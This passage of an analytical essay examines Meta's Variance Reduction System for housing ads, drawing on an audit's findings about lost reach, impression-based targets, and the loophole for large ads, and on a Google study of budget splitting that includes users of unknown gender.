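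Shifting spending from one group to another can't by itself explain a loss for both groups. At fixed prices, the money an ad stops spending on one group can buy more impressions in the other. When both groups lose, either the price of reaching at least one of them has risen, the ad has left money unspent, or the same people have been shown the ad more often. A rise in price seems likely here, because the VRS raises bids to win auctions that the ad would otherwise lose, and those auctions tend to be more expensive.

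But the average loss is small enough that an underserved group should usually still gain when the original skew is large. Suppose a group gets 30% of the impressions and its target is 42%. The controller raises its share to 42%, while total reach falls by 9.82%. If reach divides between the groups in the same way as impressions, the group's reach rises by about 26%. If its original share had been 40%, its reach would fall by about 5%. The group breaks even at an original share of just under 38%.

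The controller therefore helps most with the most skewed ads, and can leave everyone worse off when it acts on an ad that was nearly balanced. Most ads in the audit had little gender skew before the controller acted. If the same was true of the hair-product ad, that may explain why all three of its gender comparisons showed levelling down but only one of its three racial comparisons did.

The one racial comparison is harder to explain. White users' share of impressions rose from at most 40% to at least 56%. For them to still lose reach, total reach must have fallen by about 29% or more, again assuming that reach and impressions divide in the same way. That is about three times the average loss. With a $20 ad and separate audiences, some of the drop could be due to chance in the auctions.

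The hair-product ad favoured Black users and women from the start, so white users and men were the underserved groups. The Justice Department was concerned about the opposite case, a housing ad that mostly reaches white users. A breakdown of the golf ad, which the auditors expected to favour white men, would be closer to that case.

### Impressions, people and large ads

Part of the problem is that the settlement defines success by counting impressions, not people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half women, the variance is zero because women received 100 of the 200 impressions, even though only one of the 101 people who saw the ad was a woman.

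A system that minimized cost under this target would show the ad again to the same woman whenever that was cheaper than reaching another one. The audit did not find that the VRS does this. The audit's remedy is simple in any case, because Meta already reports reach to advertisers and could calculate the variance from it.

The settlement also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. The 81% target for estimated race allows up to 19% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% threshold. If those were the biggest campaigns, they could account for most of the ads people see.

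The researchers used a sample of about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024 as a stand-in for housing ads. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions in total, most of them from a few large campaigns.

| Share of ads that may exceed the threshold | Impressions affected if the ads are chosen at random | Impressions affected if they are the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (10% threshold, race) | 19% | 78.9% |
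| 39% (5% threshold, race) | 39% | 90.3% |

These figures show what the settlement permits, and they are not evidence that Meta exempts large ads. The audit couldn't have detected such a policy, since all its own ads were small. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence against one, because from May to August 2024 the larger ads met the 10% threshold for estimated race slightly more often than ads in general. However, the very largest ads are so few that they could have missed the threshold without changing these rates much. Housing campaigns may also be more alike in size than political ones, in which case the loophole would be smaller.

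Guidehouse could easily settle this question, because the data it receives from Meta include the number of impressions for each ad. It could calculate the share of impressions, rather than the share of ads, that belongs to ads within the threshold. Imana and colleagues recommend this kind of check and separate targets for campaigns of different sizes.

Other discrepancies would be harder to resolve because Meta hasn't published the strength of the random noise in its counts. If an outsider's measurements disagreed with Meta's, the company could attribute the difference to the noise, and the outsider couldn't test that. Imana and colleagues suggest that official reviewers should run their own test ads.

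*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) turns the audit's criticisms into minimum standards for such systems. Two of the auditors gave feedback on the text, so it is not independent support for their findings. The paper also argues that a target should not depend on how the platform delivered ads in the past. If Meta showed women few ads of any kind last month, the target for showing housing ads to women this month is lower too, and the VRS will hold delivery to that lower figure.

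### Splitting the budget

To test whether other methods of balancing an audience also reduce reach, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler one. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and gender. They then compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad under the VRS, again in 36 pairs.

Splitting the budget reached more people than the VRS did in the large majority of comparisons, for Black, white, male and female users alike, so the cost per person was lower. A likely reason is that Meta's ordinary system could still search for the cheapest impressions within each group, whereas the VRS changes bids by fixed amounts.

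Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, as the researchers acknowledge, because one group may cost more to reach than another. The comparison also favored the simpler method, because the four campaigns used race and gender from voter records, while the VRS had only estimates of race. If Meta split budgets itself, it would have to use the same estimates, and some of the benefit might disappear. The experiment is good evidence that the VRS wastes some of advertisers' money, but weaker evidence of how much a practical alternative would save.

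Housing advertisers also cannot legally target people by race or gender, so Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budget for them, using the estimates it already makes for the VRS. Meta would then be acting on each person's estimated race, which it designed the VRS to avoid. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues, however, that if the VRS achieves its goal, the end effect is no different from using demographics directly.

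That is true of the totals but not of individuals, because the VRS has to estimate group membership from behaviour. If the budget were split using accurate records, a woman would be counted as a woman whatever she clicked on.

### People whose gender is unknown

Splitting a budget by group leaves out anyone the platform can't classify. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied this problem with a US state agency that used Google Search ads to promote its small-business services. The agency wanted men and women to see the ads equally often. Google labels each user as male, female or unknown. People in the unknown group may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason not to exclude them.

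Google doesn't let advertisers target only users of unknown gender, but it does let them target those users together with either women or men. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between running a campaign for women alongside one for men and unknown users, and running a campaign for men alongside one for women and unknown users. Each campaign received half of the budget. The new campaigns ran for six weeks in early 2025, and the researchers compared them with 31 weeks of the agency's original ads, which had targeted everyone.

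The agency ran one set of ads to maximize clicks and another to maximize conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links within its website. The table gives men's share of impressions among users with a known gender.

| Targeting | Ads maximizing clicks | Ads maximizing conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

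Single-gender campaigns reduced the skew among the ads that maximized clicks, but they overcorrected the other ads, which had been almost balanced, and created a new skew towards men. Corpus and Koenecke present the campaigns that included unknown users as a useful middle ground, which is reasonable for cost because they were cheaper than single-gender campaigns, though more expensive than targeting everyone. The claim is weak for impressions, since a change from 55.0% to 54.7% is well within the margin of error. By the researchers' own estimate, that change would have brought the ads to only about 400 more women over the original campaign, compared with more than 4,000 under single-gender targeting.

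The same experiment contains a small example of a matched aggregate. Under single-gender targeting, 49.9% of the spending on click-maximizing ads went toward reaching men, but men received 52.2% of the impressions. This implies that showing an ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing one to a man. An agency that checked only its spending would have believed it had reached parity. Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the budgets continually as costs change, which would make the method a feedback controller like the VRS, except that it would adjust budgets instead of bids.

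Their results also qualify the case against Meta. Splitting the budget was cheaper than the VRS in the 2025 audit, but on Google it cost substantially more than leaving the ads alone. Some loss of reach may therefore be unavoidable when balancing an audience, with the VRS adding to it. The two studies used different platforms, and Google's single-gender campaigns ran alongside the mixed ones instead of replacing them, so the size of the unavoidable loss is still unknown.

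Meta's measure of gender variance leaves out impressions shown to people whose gender Meta doesn't know. If delivery to these people changed, the change would not appear in the compliance figures for gender.

### Where the shortfall comes from

There is no sign that the ranking model got around the constraint. Meta doesn't train it against the variance target, and under the housing label the controller overrode its rankings. The 2019 restrictions limited which characteristics the algorithm could use, but it could still use others that correlate with race and gender, and the skew persisted. The VRS instead measures who sees the ad, so using correlated characteristics doesn't get around it.

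Meta bears more of the responsibility for employment and credit ads, since it announced that the VRS covered them but apparently did much less to correct their audiences. The audit does not show displacement, in which controlling housing ads would have made the others more skewed. It has no measurements from before the VRS, and the employment and credit ads were if anything slightly more balanced than the uncontrolled ones. Meta had published no targets for these categories, so it did not break one, and outsiders couldn't check its promise to cover them until someone ran the ads.

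The loss of reach in housing ads results mainly from a flaw in the settlement's wording. The Justice Department asked for audiences with the right proportions, and Meta delivered them. The targets did not require Meta to increase, or even maintain, the number of people who saw the ads. Meta chose a method that passes the cost to advertisers when a cheaper one may have been available, but it had no obligation to look for one. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the controller not reduce an ad's total impressions, and having Meta share the cost by changing how it prices these ads.

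A lawsuit over education ads could let a court impose better terms. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, a civil rights group alleges that Meta's delivery algorithms discriminate in showing ads for colleges, and Brookings reports that the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the case. The housing settlement doesn't cover such ads. But when the researchers in the audit labelled ads for two universities as housing, the VRS brought their racial variance below 10% every time.
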